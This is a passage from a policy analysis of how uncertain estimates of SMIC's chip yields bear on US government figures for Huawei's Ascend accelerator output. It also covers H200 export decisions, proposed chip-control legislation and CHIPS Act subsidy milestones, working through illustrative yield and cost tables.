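| 5 percent | 56 percent | 11,100 |
| 10 percent | 28 percent | 5,600 |
| 20 percent | 14 percent | 2,800 |
| 40 percent | 7 percent | 1,400 |

An analyst needs outside evidence to choose between the rows. CSIS's 20 percent yield would imply an allocation of 14 percent. Full allocation at the same yield would produce 1.44 million 910Cs, about seven times Kessler's ceiling.

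Low yield alone is a poor explanation. If all 7,000 wafers a month in Morgan Stanley's estimate for 2025 carried 910C dies, SMIC's yield would have to be about 8 percent to produce only 200,000 chips. That isn't impossible, since the weaker reports about SMIC's phone chips imply something similar, but it is less than half the yield that CSIS's sources gave for the Ascend die itself.

Low allocation is easier to believe, because phone processors were better business for SMIC. Huawei also had more than a million TSMC dies in storage, so it could build Ascend accelerators from those and use SMIC's wafers for phone processors, which had no such stockpile.

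Timing would lower the total further, because SMIC started the wafers for 2025's chips between August 2024 and July 2025 and was short of tools for much of that period. If it started an average of 3,500 Ascend wafers a month, half of Morgan Stanley's figure for 2025, a 20 percent yield would give 252,000 910Cs and a 16 percent yield about 202,000. A slow start and a fairly poor yield would therefore be enough to bring output down to Kessler's figure.

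If SMIC made few Ascend dies because Huawei preferred to use the wafers for phones, 200,000 was a forecast of production rather than an estimate of capacity. In that case, SMIC could have made many more Ascend dies by giving up phone chips. Congress would want the forecast to judge the Chinese market that year, but the higher number to judge how Huawei might respond to tighter controls.

The product mix adds a smaller uncertainty. If packaging yields were the same, SMIC could make 200,000 single-die 910Bs with half as many wafers. The implied allocation would fall from 14 to 7 percent at a 20 percent yield.

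### "A few million" in 2026

The second figure became public in December 2025, in news coverage of President Trump's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) relied on one unnamed person familiar with the deliberations. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* quotes the passage saying that officials had concluded Huawei would be "capable in 2026 of producing a few million" 910Cs. US officials don't appear to have publicly confirmed the number or published a newer one.

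Even "a few" is imprecise, since it could reasonably mean two million or four million, a twofold difference as large as that between the two disputed yields for SMIC. The next table shows the share of wafers that SMIC would have to use for 910Cs, assuming a 75 percent packaging yield.

| Wafers per month | 2 million at 20% yield | 2 million at 40% yield | 3 million at 20% yield | 3 million at 40% yield |
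|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Impossible | 69 percent | Impossible | Impossible |
| 50,000 | 56 percent | 28 percent | 83 percent | 42 percent |
| 60,000 | 46 percent | 23 percent | 69 percent | 35 percent |

The first row is the upper limit that Nikkei reported for all of China in February 2026. At that level, SMIC couldn't make 3 million 910Cs even if it stopped making phone chips and doubled its yield to 40 percent. The second row is SMIC's target for the end of 2025, and the third is SemiAnalysis's capacity estimate for 2026. At either of these levels, SMIC could make enough dies, but at a 20 percent yield Huawei would have to give up much of its phone production.

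Officials may also have counted other factories. KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* reports that Hua Hong and several chipmakers linked to Huawei are expanding advanced production or aim to start it. At a 20 percent yield, every 10,000 wafers a month used entirely for 910Cs would add 720,000 chips a year. But these factories could hardly have contributed that much in 2026, since Nikkei's limit of 20,000 covers the whole country.

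The figure cannot be a forecast of finished chips, because Huawei would not have enough memory to make that many. At a 75 percent packaging yield, 3 million working 910Cs would need 4 million packages and 32 million stacks of HBM. SemiAnalysis traced only 13 million foreign stacks to China, and Huawei had already used many of them. Even 2 million chips would need about 21 million stacks. Huawei later avoided part of the shortage by using slower memory in the Ascend 950PR, but Bloomberg's source was talking about the 910C.

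Estimates of what Huawei would actually make were much lower. Tom's Hardware compares the official figure with Huawei's reported plan to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026. Nvidia expected SMIC to have made a little over 700,000 in total by the end of 2026. The officials' estimate was therefore several times higher than Nvidia's, even though Nvidia had an interest in a high estimate.

Total computing power gives the same result. A 910C reportedly performs 800 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so by Epoch AI's method it equals about 0.81 of an H100. Three million 910Cs would equal 2.4 million H100s, or about 11 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. Epoch AI's own estimate for Huawei is below 4 percent, and reaches only 6 percent at the extremes of its confidence intervals. Feith (2026) gave a Senate committee a lower estimate in June, saying that, according to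 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Huawei would probably make only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

"A few million" most likely described how many 910Cs could be made with SMIC's dies under favourable conditions. Two well-known publications had given estimates of this kind. CSIS estimated millions of 910Cs a year if SMIC made nothing else at 7 nanometres, and SemiAnalysis estimated 5 million or more in 2026 if every die had memory. Neither expected its condition to be met. Repeating either number without its condition would give something like the officials' estimate. There is no public evidence that this happened, and officials may have had their own intelligence.

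### Why the jump doesn't reveal a rise in yield

If "a few million" means three million, the two official figures differ by a factor of 15. The arithmetic doesn't support the conclusion that SMIC made a breakthrough in yield, though an official comparing the figures might draw it. A rise from 20,000 to 50,000 wafers a month accounts for a factor of 2.5. The remaining factor of six could be explained if yield doubled and allocation tripled, from 14 to 42 percent. On a logarithmic scale, yield would then account for about a quarter of the increase.

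Yield might also account for none of the increase. Suppose officials assumed a 20 percent yield both times, but estimated in June how many chips SMIC would make with 14 percent of 20,000 wafers a month, and in December how many it could make with 83 percent of 50,000. Their estimates would be 200,000 and 3 million chips, and the difference would come entirely from the number of wafers.

Both figures are also extreme compared with the published evidence. The lognormal model with a 90 percent range of 280,000 to 2.1 million, which loosely follows estimates for SMIC in 2025, gives about a 1 percent chance of 200,000 chips or fewer and about the same chance of 3 million or more. The model is too low for 2026 if SMIC met its wafer target, and too high for early 2025, when SMIC had fewer tools. Even so, officials who believed one figure in June and the other in December had either learned a great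 deal in six months or changed what they were measuring.

Each number also supported the argument it was presented with. A low number suggested that controls were working, and a high one suggested that withholding the H200 would achieve little. This is a reason for caution about the numbers, as with Nvidia's report, but it doesn't show which was closer to the truth.

### What the officials left out

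Kessler's most serious omission was the source of the dies. A phrase such as "using dies made in China" would have shown whether his figure conflicted with SemiAnalysis's total or described only part of it.

He also gave a ceiling without a lower bound. "At or below 200,000" would be true whether SMIC made 180,000 chips or none. The difference matters for policy, because a country that can't make any Ascend dies is much further from independence than one that makes enough for 180,000 chips. Bera and much of the press treated the ceiling as a best estimate.

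Neither figure came with a yield or a wafer count, so outsiders can't tell whether Kessler's staff expected SMIC to use 2,800 wafers a month at a 20 percent yield or 5,600 at 10 percent. Knowing which would have helped Congress anticipate how production could grow. A factory with a low yield and many Ascend wafers can increase its output by removing defects, while one with a better yield and few Ascend wafers can increase it within months by making fewer phone chips.

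The public also didn't learn how confident officials were. Kessler called his number an assessment, but the rules that require intelligence agencies to state their confidence don't apply to the Commerce Department. The December figure reached readers through one anonymous person, who may have left out caveats from the original estimate.

Three days after Bloomberg's report, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China asked Lutnick for a briefing by 15 January 2026 on the evidence and analysis behind the H200 decision. A briefing can be private, so Congress may now know more than the public.

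Outsiders can't establish what yield either number was based on, or whether the December estimate came from intelligence or from published studies. They could test Kessler's figure, read as a limit on domestic production alone, by taking apart more 910Cs. If Huawei made 805,000 Ascend units in 2025 and at most 200,000 had SMIC dies, SMIC's share was no more than a quarter. In a random sample of 20 units from that year, the chance of finding SMIC dies in ten or more would then be less than 2 percent, so such a result would be strong evidence against Kessler's ceiling. As with serial numbers, a random sample would be hard to get, particularly if Huawei put its TSMC dies into the earliest batches.

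## Using uncertain estimates in export-control decisions

Uncertainty about yield matters to an export-control decision only if the plausible range of output includes the point where officials would change their decision. Suppose officials would allow a chip sale if Huawei could make more than 1 million accelerators a year, and refuse it otherwise. An estimate of 200,000 to 800,000 is very uncertain, but every value in it leads to a refusal. An estimate of 900,000 to 1.1 million is much more precise, but it could lead to either decision.

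Officials should therefore choose the threshold before they ask for better intelligence.

### What a better estimate is worth

The two possible mistakes may not be equally harmful. If officials allow a sale when Chinese output is low, they give China computing power it couldn't have made. If they refuse a sale when Chinese output is high, American companies lose sales and China loses little. This table assigns an invented amount of harm to each outcome, in arbitrary units.

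| Decision | Chinese output is low | Chinese output is high |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the sale | 10 | 0 |
| Refuse the sale | 0 | 4 |

The average cost of allowing the sale is 10 times the chance that output is low, and the average cost of refusing is 4 times the chance that it is high. The two are equal at this point:

chance of high output needed to allow = cost of wrongly allowing ÷ (cost of wrongly allowing + cost of wrongly refusing)

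With these costs, the answer is 10 ÷ 14, or about 71 percent, so officials should refuse the sale even if they think high output is somewhat more likely than not.

In the earlier lognormal example, the central estimate is 760,000 accelerators. If high output means anything above 1 million, its chance is 33 percent, so officials should refuse, with an average loss of 1.3 units. If they could learn the true output first, they would never make a mistake, and the average loss would fall by 1.3 units to zero. The amount by which the average loss falls when officials learn something before they decide is called the value of information.

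Learning only the yield is worth almost nothing here, as the next table shows.

| What officials learn | Chance of high output | Better decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33 percent | Refuse |
| Die yield is 20 percent | 14 percent | Refuse |
| Die yield is 40 percent | 55 percent | Refuse |
| Allocation is 10 percent | Less than 1 percent | Refuse |
| Allocation is 50 percent | 93 percent | Allow |

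A yield above about 51 percent would change the decision, but that is very unlikely in this example. An allocation above about 36 percent would also change it, and has roughly a one in six chance of occurring. Learning the allocation would cut the average cost from 1.3 units to just under 1.

The result depends on how officials weigh two possible mistakes, blocking the sale when output is high and allowing it when output is low. If the two were equally bad, officials would allow the sale whenever high output was more likely than low. A yield above about 37 percent would then change their decision, so the dispute over whether the yield is 20 or 40 percent would matter. Two officials with the same evidence who weigh the mistakes differently can reasonably disagree about whether a better yield figure is worth paying for.

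Analysts should not adjust an estimate to account for the harm an error might cause. Raising an estimate of Huawei's output "to be safe" may not make anyone safer, because a high figure can support both tighter controls on chipmaking machines and looser controls on chips.

### The H200 decision

The Trump administration announced on 8 December 2025 that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. According to CFR, the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, the best Nvidia chip that China could legally buy until then. Concern about Huawei's growing output was part of the reason for the decision.

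Chris McGuire, the senior fellow who wrote CFR's analysis, tested whether a much higher estimate of that output would change his conclusion. He doubled what he regarded as the high end of public estimates.

| Year | Huawei chips, median case | Huawei chips, high case | Huawei's computing output as a share of Nvidia's, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | About 5 percent |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | About 4 percent |
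| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | About 2 percent |

In the high case, Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, but its share still falls. McGuire expects Nvidia to make more chips each year too, and to improve its chips much faster than Huawei does.

Several outside estimates for 2025 were already about as high as the high case of 800,000, which McGuire mistakenly called double the highest public estimates. His conclusion still holds, because doubling the 2025 figure again would bring Huawei to only about 10 percent of Nvidia's output. It also holds for 2026, whether officials use Epoch AI's estimate (at most 6 percent) or their own estimate of "a few million" 910Cs (about 11 percent, if that means 3 million).

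Yield also can't exceed 100 percent. If SMIC raised it from 20 percent to that limit, the same wafers would produce five times as many working chips. That would raise a 4 percent share to 20 percent, assuming Huawei could get enough memory. So an official who would allow H200 sales only if Huawei were close to matching Nvidia doesn't need to know SMIC's yield.

### Comparing Huawei with Chinese demand

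But Nvidia's total output may be the wrong comparison. According to Lawfare, the administration believes that selling chips to China serves American interests better than leaving the market to Chinese suppliers. Sales bring revenue to American chipmakers and a 25 percent tariff to the Treasury. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

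On this view, officials should compare Huawei's output with Chinese demand. If Huawei can supply most Chinese buyers, a ban on the H200 costs Nvidia sales without leaving China short of chips. If it can't, the ban leaves buyers with fewer chips than they want.

Suppose Chinese companies want 2 million H100-equivalents a year. The 880,000 that Epoch AI estimates Huawei will produce in 2026 would meet 44 percent of that demand, and twice as many would meet 88 percent. A twofold error could easily change the decision of an official whose threshold was whether Huawei could supply most of the Chinese market, even though Huawei's output would still be less than 8 percent of Nvidia's.

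McGuire replies that Chinese demand for computing power is growing exponentially while production grows linearly, so the shortage will get worse. That would weaken the case for selling, but the argument depends on estimates of demand instead of yield, and demand is also hard to measure.

Epoch AI argues that export controls push more Chinese developers onto Ascend chips, where they find software faults that Huawei can then fix. Growth in Huawei's output could speed this up by putting more Ascends in use, so an official worried about competition in 2030 has another reason to care about yield now. Epoch AI thinks the process has barely begun, and says Chinese AI labs still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

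The estimate also affects how large H200 sales look relative to China's own production. McGuire calculates that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself in any year until 2028 or 2029. The H200 has about the same peak computing rate as the H100, so those chips would provide 3.4 times the computing power that Epoch AI estimates Huawei will produce in 2026. The ratio would fall to 1.7 if Huawei made twice as much, and to 1.2 if it made 3 million 910Cs. In all three cases the sales would more than double China's new supply, so someone who wants to keep that supply small should oppose them whatever the yield.

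### Few H200s reached China

In January 2026 the United States began reviewing H200 export applications individually, subject to security conditions, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

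*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that H200 deliveries to China were still negligible in mid-July. The first went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

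Reuters reported that by early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter ending 25 October. It then stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

At an assumed price of $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s. That is less than 3 percent of the 3 million in McGuire's scenario and about 9 percent of Huawei's estimated output for 2026 in H100-equivalents. The chips in Hong Kong would add another 68 percent.

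An official who knew SMIC's yield exactly could still have badly misjudged how many H200s would reach China. Beijing's refusal of the H200 also does not show that Huawei could meet demand. Reuters says Beijing wanted to reduce China's dependence on American technology even as its companies needed more computing power. McGuire thought Beijing's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic.

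### Tying exports to the best Chinese chip

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, proposed a rule in August 2025 that would rely on annual estimates of Chinese production. Under the rule, American companies could sell China only chips at most marginally better than the best chip China could make itself at a "commercially relevant scale". The limit would rise as Chinese chips improved. Moolenaar also wanted to hold China's total computing power to 10 percent of America's.

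Officials could set the performance limit without knowing yields. The limit would use four measures the Commerce Department already applies to AI chips: processing performance, performance per unit of chip area, memory bandwidth, and the speed of connections between chips. Engineers can test most of these on a single chip, but officials need a production estimate to decide whether China makes that chip at scale.

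Moolenaar's letter to Commerce Secretary Lutnick doesn't define "commercially relevant scale". For illustration, suppose SMIC uses 5,000 wafers a month for the Ascend 910C and 75 percent of packages work. The table shows whether the chip would qualify under three possible definitions.

| Die yield | 910Cs per year | At least 100,000 | At least 500,000 | At least 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 180,000 | Yes | No | No |
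| 20 percent | 360,000 | Yes | No | No |
| 40 percent | 720,000 | Yes | Yes | No |

The dispute over whether the yield is 20 or 40 percent matters only if officials choose the middle definition, under which the 910C would qualify at a yield of about 28 percent or more. A small error in an estimate near that threshold could then change which American chips were legal to sell.

Officials could instead define scale by profit. If a wafer cost a hypothetical $10,000, the silicon in each working 910C would cost about $1,700 at a 20 percent yield and $830 at 40 percent. The difference is only about 5 percent of the chip's 2026 price of more than 110,000 yuan, or roughly $16,000. Huawei might therefore profit from the chip even at a yield that would worry an ordinary manufacturer, because its customers have few alternatives.

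The source of the dies also matters because Moolenaar would count only what China can make domestically. If most 910Cs contain TSMC dies, sales of the chip are weak evidence of whether it qualifies. In the same letter, he described Commerce's figure of 200,000 as the number of Ascends Huawei could "indigenously manufacture" in 2025. This fits the explanation that officials left out TSMC's dies, though the wording may be Moolenaar's own.

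Suppose officials decided that China couldn't make the 910C at scale but could make the newer Ascend 950. The limit would fall, because the 950 has a lower peak computing rate. The H200's peak rate is about a quarter higher than the 910C's and twice the 950's. Officials might call a lead of a quarter marginal, but they could hardly say that of a twofold lead. An estimate of SMIC's yield could therefore determine whether the H200 was legal to sell.

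### How the 10 percent cap would change the result

Moolenaar's cap would count both chips sold to China and chips China makes itself. Suppose the United States installs 20 million H100-equivalents in a year (an invented figure), and officials apply the cap to each year's additions. China's limit would be 2 million. Ignoring smuggled chips, if Huawei makes 880,000 and other Chinese companies make none, American firms could sell China another 1.12 million. If Huawei really makes twice as many, the cap leaves room for only 240,000, so officials relying on the lower estimate would permit almost five times as many sales as they should.

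Higher Chinese output would let American companies sell better chips but fewer of them. A company that exaggerated Huawei's production might help raise the performance limit, but would also shrink its own quota.

Moolenaar wanted officials to base these limits on an annual intelligence assessment of medium or high confidence. Analysts might reach high confidence about a chip's performance, because they can test one, but only low confidence about how many SMIC can make. Moolenaar doesn't explain in the letter what officials should do in that case. They could keep the previous year's limits or refuse all new sales, and that choice could affect trade more than the estimate does.

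Analysts could also judge whether production capacity reaches a given level, which is easier than estimating it exactly. For example, they may have medium confidence that China can make at least 100,000 AI chips a year even when any single figure for yield deserves low confidence. Officials who want a workable rule should base it on a production level far from the disputed part of the range.

### Equipment controls and yield

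Chip sales add to China's supply without changing how well its factories work. Equipment controls can reduce the number of wafers a factory processes. They can also reduce the share of dies that work if they keep out inspection tools.

Losing inspection tools hurts large dies most. The table shows the effect if the loss leaves a factory with 25 percent more fatal defects than it would otherwise have. It uses the Poisson model and starts from the defect density that gives a 20 percent yield on the Ascend 910B.

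| Die | Yield with the tools | Yield without them | Good dies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor, 137 mm² | 72 percent | 66 percent | 8 percent |
| Ascend 950, 400 mm² | 38 percent | 30 percent | 21 percent |
| Ascend 910B, 666 mm² | 20 percent | 13 percent | 33 percent |

The 25 percent figure is an assumption, and nobody outside SMIC could easily measure the true value. Such a control would hurt 910B output four times as much as phone processor output. Huawei could make up for the loss by giving Ascend 50 percent more wafers, which would leave fewer for its phones. It could also choose smaller dies, as it did with the 950.

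The effect of a control is harder to estimate than the yield, because officials have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the control. If SMIC would have eliminated 25 percent of its fatal defects in a year but eliminated only 10 percent because it lacked tools, its 910B yield would rise from 20 to 23 percent instead of to 30 percent. The control would have cut output by about a fifth, but a critic could cite the higher yield as proof that it had failed.

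Export controls also have to restrict the input that limits production. While memory is scarce, lowering CXMT's memory yield could reduce the number of finished accelerators, but lowering SMIC's processor yield wouldn't. Officials deciding where to restrict inspection tools may therefore benefit more from knowing which factory is the bottleneck than from knowing either yield precisely.

### The MATCH Act

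In April 2026 members of both houses of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, a bill to extend American equipment controls to allied suppliers. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon as its main targets. Tom's Hardware reports that an amended version kept its restrictions on immersion lithography and a 150-day deadline for allies to align their rules. The Commerce Department can now loosen or tighten equipment controls on its own. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the bill would write the controls into law, making them much harder to change.

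A wrong yield estimate would do more harm if it shaped the MATCH Act than if it shaped an ordinary rule, because officials can revise a rule themselves but would need Congress to revise the Act.

The restrictions on scanners would probably affect SMIC's expansion more than its present output, since it had spare scanners in late 2024. If, for example, they stopped SMIC from adding 10,000 wafers a month, all for 910Cs, they would prevent 720,000 accelerators a year at a 20 percent yield, or 1.44 million at 40 percent. The restrictions would therefore prevent more chips if SMIC's yield were higher. If the supply of memory was limiting accelerator production, they might not prevent any at first.

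Lawmakers must weigh this benefit against the harm to allies. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reported on 2 December that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden had backed Dutch opposition to the bill, which was still before Congress. The EU's trade chief, Maros Sefcovic, said that allies must agree on controls and that Europe's existing controls were effective. *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026) reports similar objections from the Dutch government.

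A better yield figure matters only to lawmakers who think that 1.4 million fewer Chinese accelerators would justify the dispute but 700,000 fewer would not. Other lawmakers would reach the same conclusion with either number.

### Bills and rules that depend on production estimates

Moolenaar, Huizenga and five other members of the U.S. House introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) ten days after the H200 announcement. As introduced, the bill would cancel existing licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department would have to refuse new ones until 14 days after it had sent Congress a national security strategy containing an intelligence assessment of China's AI chip production in fiscal year 2026. The assessment would have to compare Chinese output with that of the United States and its allies, and consider what China could do with only its own chips, machines and components.

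The bill would require an estimate before chips could be sold, but it doesn't state how much Chinese production would justify a sale. It also requires officials to certify that each licence won't "adversely impact" the American lead in installed computing power. Under a strict reading, no sale could pass, because every chip sold adds to China's total, so a better yield estimate would be irrelevant. If officials allowed small effects, China's own output would matter. A sale of 100,000 H100-equivalents would add 10 percent to a Chinese installed total of 1 million, but only 5 percent to 2 million.

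In August 2026 U.S. Senators Husted and Warner proposed the *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), which would require officials to collect much more detail. The first report would be due within 180 days, with further reports annually for three years. For advanced Chinese factories, officials would have to report monthly capacity, the percentage used for AI chips, and the yield on those chips at each site. The reports would also cover die sizes, memory yields, and the number and origin of factory machines, including inspection tools. A House Rules Committee document from June contains an amendment with the same requirements for factory capacity and yield.

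These reports would cover most of the terms in the output formula. But officials could repeat the confusion over 20 and 40 percent if they reported yields without saying whether the figures included partly working dies.

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 relies much less on production estimates. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, and for shipments to five more countries. Officials can apply these provisions by finding out who will use the chips and where.

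The same rule makes it harder for foundries to treat advanced chips from unapproved designers as exempt from controls. If this stops Huawei from again using shell companies to obtain foreign-made dies, more of its future output will depend on SMIC, and estimates of that output will be more sensitive to SMIC's yield.

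## Using yield evidence in subsidy decisions

A government that pays for a chip factory can ask the company for its yield, and a company that wants the money has a reason to answer. But officials often commit the money before the factory has made anything, so the yield they see is a forecast. It may be too high, or the factory may take years longer than planned to reach it.

### What the US government asks for

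The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to help companies build and expand semiconductor factories in the United States. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, runs the programme. Its funding notice, *CHIPS Incentives Program*, requires applicants to break down expected revenue by capacity, utilisation, "assumed yield" and price, and to justify their assumptions. Applicants must also test how the project would perform if things went better or worse than planned, for example if the timing of yield changed.

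NIST's non-binding *Guiding Principles for Full Application Financial Model* (2023) recommends a separate yield for each type of wafer and forecasts that cover the factory's whole useful life, which NIST puts at 20 years or more. It also recommends that applicants submit a working spreadsheet, so that officials can lower the yield and see the effect on profit. Outside analysts run similar calculations for SMIC, but they have to guess the inputs.

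Federal law exempts these figures from freedom-of-information requests, and an official who leaks a trade secret can go to prison. The Commerce Department can share them with consultants. Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024) names TechInsights, the firm that took apart Huawei's 910C, as the government's technical adviser.

Under the notice, federal employees may use applicants' data to run the subsidy programme or as the law otherwise requires. That wording may prevent export-control officials, who work in the same department, from using the yields of subsidised factories as a benchmark for SMIC.

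The public knows that Commerce collected yield forecasts, but not how much weight it gave them. GAO's audit *Information on Projects Funded to Strengthen U.S. Supply Chain* (2025) lists the six criteria Commerce used to choose projects and gives examples of the evidence Commerce considered for each. The examples include customer commitments, construction plans and credit risk, but not yield.

### Why a forecast could be too high or too low

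Applicants have reasons to overstate or understate their yield forecasts. A high forecast makes a project look commercially and technically sound, which helps it win an award. A low forecast reduces the project's expected profit, which could lead to a larger award because Commerce tried to give each company just enough to make the investment worthwhile.

Commerce tried to discourage companies from understating their profits. For 27 of the 40 projects it had funded by July 2025, companies agreed to give the government a share of any profit above a threshold. The median share was 22 percent. But Commerce set the thresholds well above projected profits and generally doesn't expect companies to pay anything. The agreements also don't discourage optimistic projections, since a company with a disappointing yield earns less and owes nothing.

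The company's own money is a stronger safeguard. The median award covers only 14.2 percent of a project's expected capital costs, so the company and its investors bear most of the loss if the yield is poor. That gives them a reason to forecast carefully, though they can still be wrong even when they forecast honestly.

### What targets and payments count

Commerce pays companies after they complete agreed milestones. According to GAO, the 40 projects have 161 milestones between them, covering construction, equipment installation and qualification, and minimum production levels. GAO doesn't specify whether production means wafers or working chips.

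For Intel's original award, Tech Monitor lists milestones for construction, equipment installation, wafer production and outside customers. A milestone that counted only wafers would treat a factory with a 20 percent yield the same as one with an 80 percent yield. The full milestone schedules could include yield requirements, but neither of these accounts mentions any.

Some payments come even earlier. In its grant agreement with Intel, the State of Ohio promised $300 million for each factory no later than two years after construction began. This deadline doesn't depend on how many chips the factory makes.

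National targets also leave the role of yield unclear. Commerce estimates that the projects it is funding will raise the US share of leading-edge logic chip manufacturing from zero in 2022 to 20 percent by 2030. A share of "manufacturing" could refer to wafer capacity, working chips or sales, and a factory with a low yield would look much better measured by wafer capacity than by working chips.

The European Union's target is clearer about the unit. The Council of the EU describes it as at least 20 percent of world production "in value" by 2030. Value reflects yield if customers pay only for working dies, but if they pay by the wafer, a factory with a poor yield can earn as much revenue as one with a good yield, at least until its customers leave.

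The European Court of Auditors' *The EU’s strategy for microchips* (2025) criticises the European Chips Act for lacking an impact assessment and clearly defined targets. The auditors think the EU is very unlikely to reach a 20 percent share of the global microchip market. EUbusiness reports that the European Commission itself forecasts that Europe's share will rise only from 9.8 percent in 2022 to 11.7 percent in 2030.

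Better yields could not close that gap. If prices and production elsewhere stayed the same, European factories would need to make about 89 percent more to raise their share from 11.7 to 20 percent. A factory that already had a yield above 53 percent couldn't do that with the same wafers, even if every die worked. (This is an illustration based on the Commission's forecast.)

The European Court of Auditors' summary, *Key facts and findings* (2025), notes that reaching the target depends largely on member states and private investors. The Commission controls only a small part of the announced funding, so any yield conditions are more likely to be in agreements between national governments and chipmakers than in EU-wide rules.

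### Two factories with the same number of wafers

Suppose two subsidised factories each start 20,000 wafers a month, and each wafer holds 80 dies the size of the Ascend 910B. Each factory has received $3 billion, the most that one CHIPS Act project can get without a special certification to Congress. Processing a wafer costs $10,000. One factory has a yield of 50 percent and the other 80 percent. All these inputs and the results are illustrative.

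| | 50 percent yield | 80 percent yield |
|---|---|---|
| Good dies per wafer | 40 | 64 |
| Good dies per year | 9.6 million | 15.4 million |
| Processing cost per good die | $250 | $156 |
| Subsidy per good die over five years | $63 | $39 |

Both factories would pass a milestone of 20,000 wafers a month, but only the one with the 80 percent yield would pass a milestone of 10 million good dies a year.

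The difference in profit is even larger. If customers pay $300 for each good die, the factory with the 50 percent yield makes $2,000 on each wafer, while the other makes $9,200. Either factory would break even at a yield of about 42 percent. An official reviewing an application could calculate this break-even yield from the company's spreadsheet and ask how likely the factory's yield is to fall below it.

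A yield milestone would have to specify which die is measured, because yield depends on die size. Under the Poisson model, the same two factories would have yields of about 87 and 96 percent on a phone processor of 137 square millimetres. If companies could prove their yield on a small test chip, the gap between the factories would almost disappear. The contract should also specify the test a die must pass, and require results averaged over several months so that a company can't submit only its best wafers.

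A company that could lose a payment for missing a yield milestone might avoid large dies and new processes, which usually start with low yields, and choose something easier to make. A government that wants a domestic supply of AI chips could end up paying a factory to make phone chips.

### The cost of a late improvement

Suppose a company plans for the same kind of factory to start at a yield of 50 percent and reach 80 percent in its second year. The next table compares that plan with two delays, using the same illustrative inputs and counting five years from the planned opening.

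| | Good dies in year 2 | Good dies over five years | Subsidy per good die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | 15.4 million | 71.0 million | $42 |
| Yield improves a year late | 9.6 million | 65.3 million | $46 |
| Factory opens a year late | 9.6 million | 55.7 million | $54 |

If the yield improves a year late, the factory makes 8 percent fewer good dies over five years, but 37.5 percent fewer in the second year. The delay matters little to a government that mainly wants a low average subsidy per die. It matters much more if the second year is 2030 and the government has promised to reach a certain market share by then.

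Opening a year late reduces the factory's five-year output by 22 percent. That is a larger loss than a disappointing yield causes, because a factory with a disappointing yield still makes some working dies, while an unfinished one makes none.

So far, public explanations for delays to American chip factories have focused on construction and demand. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) identifies four main causes: slow federal funding, labour shortages, a lack of customers and environmental reviews. In February 2025, Intel announced that its Ohio factory would open in 2030 instead of 2026, citing its business needs and market demand. In November 2025, Micron delayed the opening of its first New York factory from 2028 to late 2030. Demand can also speed projects up. TSMC reportedly brought forward production at its second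 Arizona factory from 2028 to 2027 because customers wanted more AI chips.

Yield isn't on the list of causes of delay, but a factory has no yield to report until it opens. Yield could become a more common cause as more of these factories start production. According to Manufacturing Dive, by April 2026 companies had met all their required milestones on time but were behind schedule on some others.

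### Yield and the terms of American awards

Commerce considered a possible improvement in yield when it negotiated at least one award. GAO reported in December 2025 that the funding could improve an unnamed company's scale, yield and delivery times for chips bought by the Defense Department, which pays the company a set mark-up above the cost of each unit. Before making the award, Commerce negotiated to ensure that any improvements would lower the price, and both departments plan to audit them.

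The audits matter because the company could lose money by reporting an improvement. Suppose the mark-up is 20 percent and the company's costs are the same as in the earlier example. If its yield rose from 50 to 80 percent, the price of a die would fall from $300 to about $188, and the company's profit on each die from $50 to $31. (GAO doesn't give the real yield or mark-up.)

Intel's award shows how quickly a government can give up its access to information. In November 2024, Commerce agreed to pay the company up to $7.865 billion as it completed milestones. Intel had to finish each milestone before a final deadline to be paid for it, so a long enough delay could have cost it money. Its Ohio factory and one of its Arizona factories also had milestones for finding customers. Poor yield could make customers harder to find, but the public explanations for the Ohio delay don't mention yield.

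According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the government amended the deal in August 2025 to remove the milestones, the profit-sharing agreement and the section on reporting. Completing a project had originally meant finishing most of the milestones. Under the amendment, Intel only had to show that it had spent at least as much on eligible costs as the maximum award, and it certified that it had already done so.

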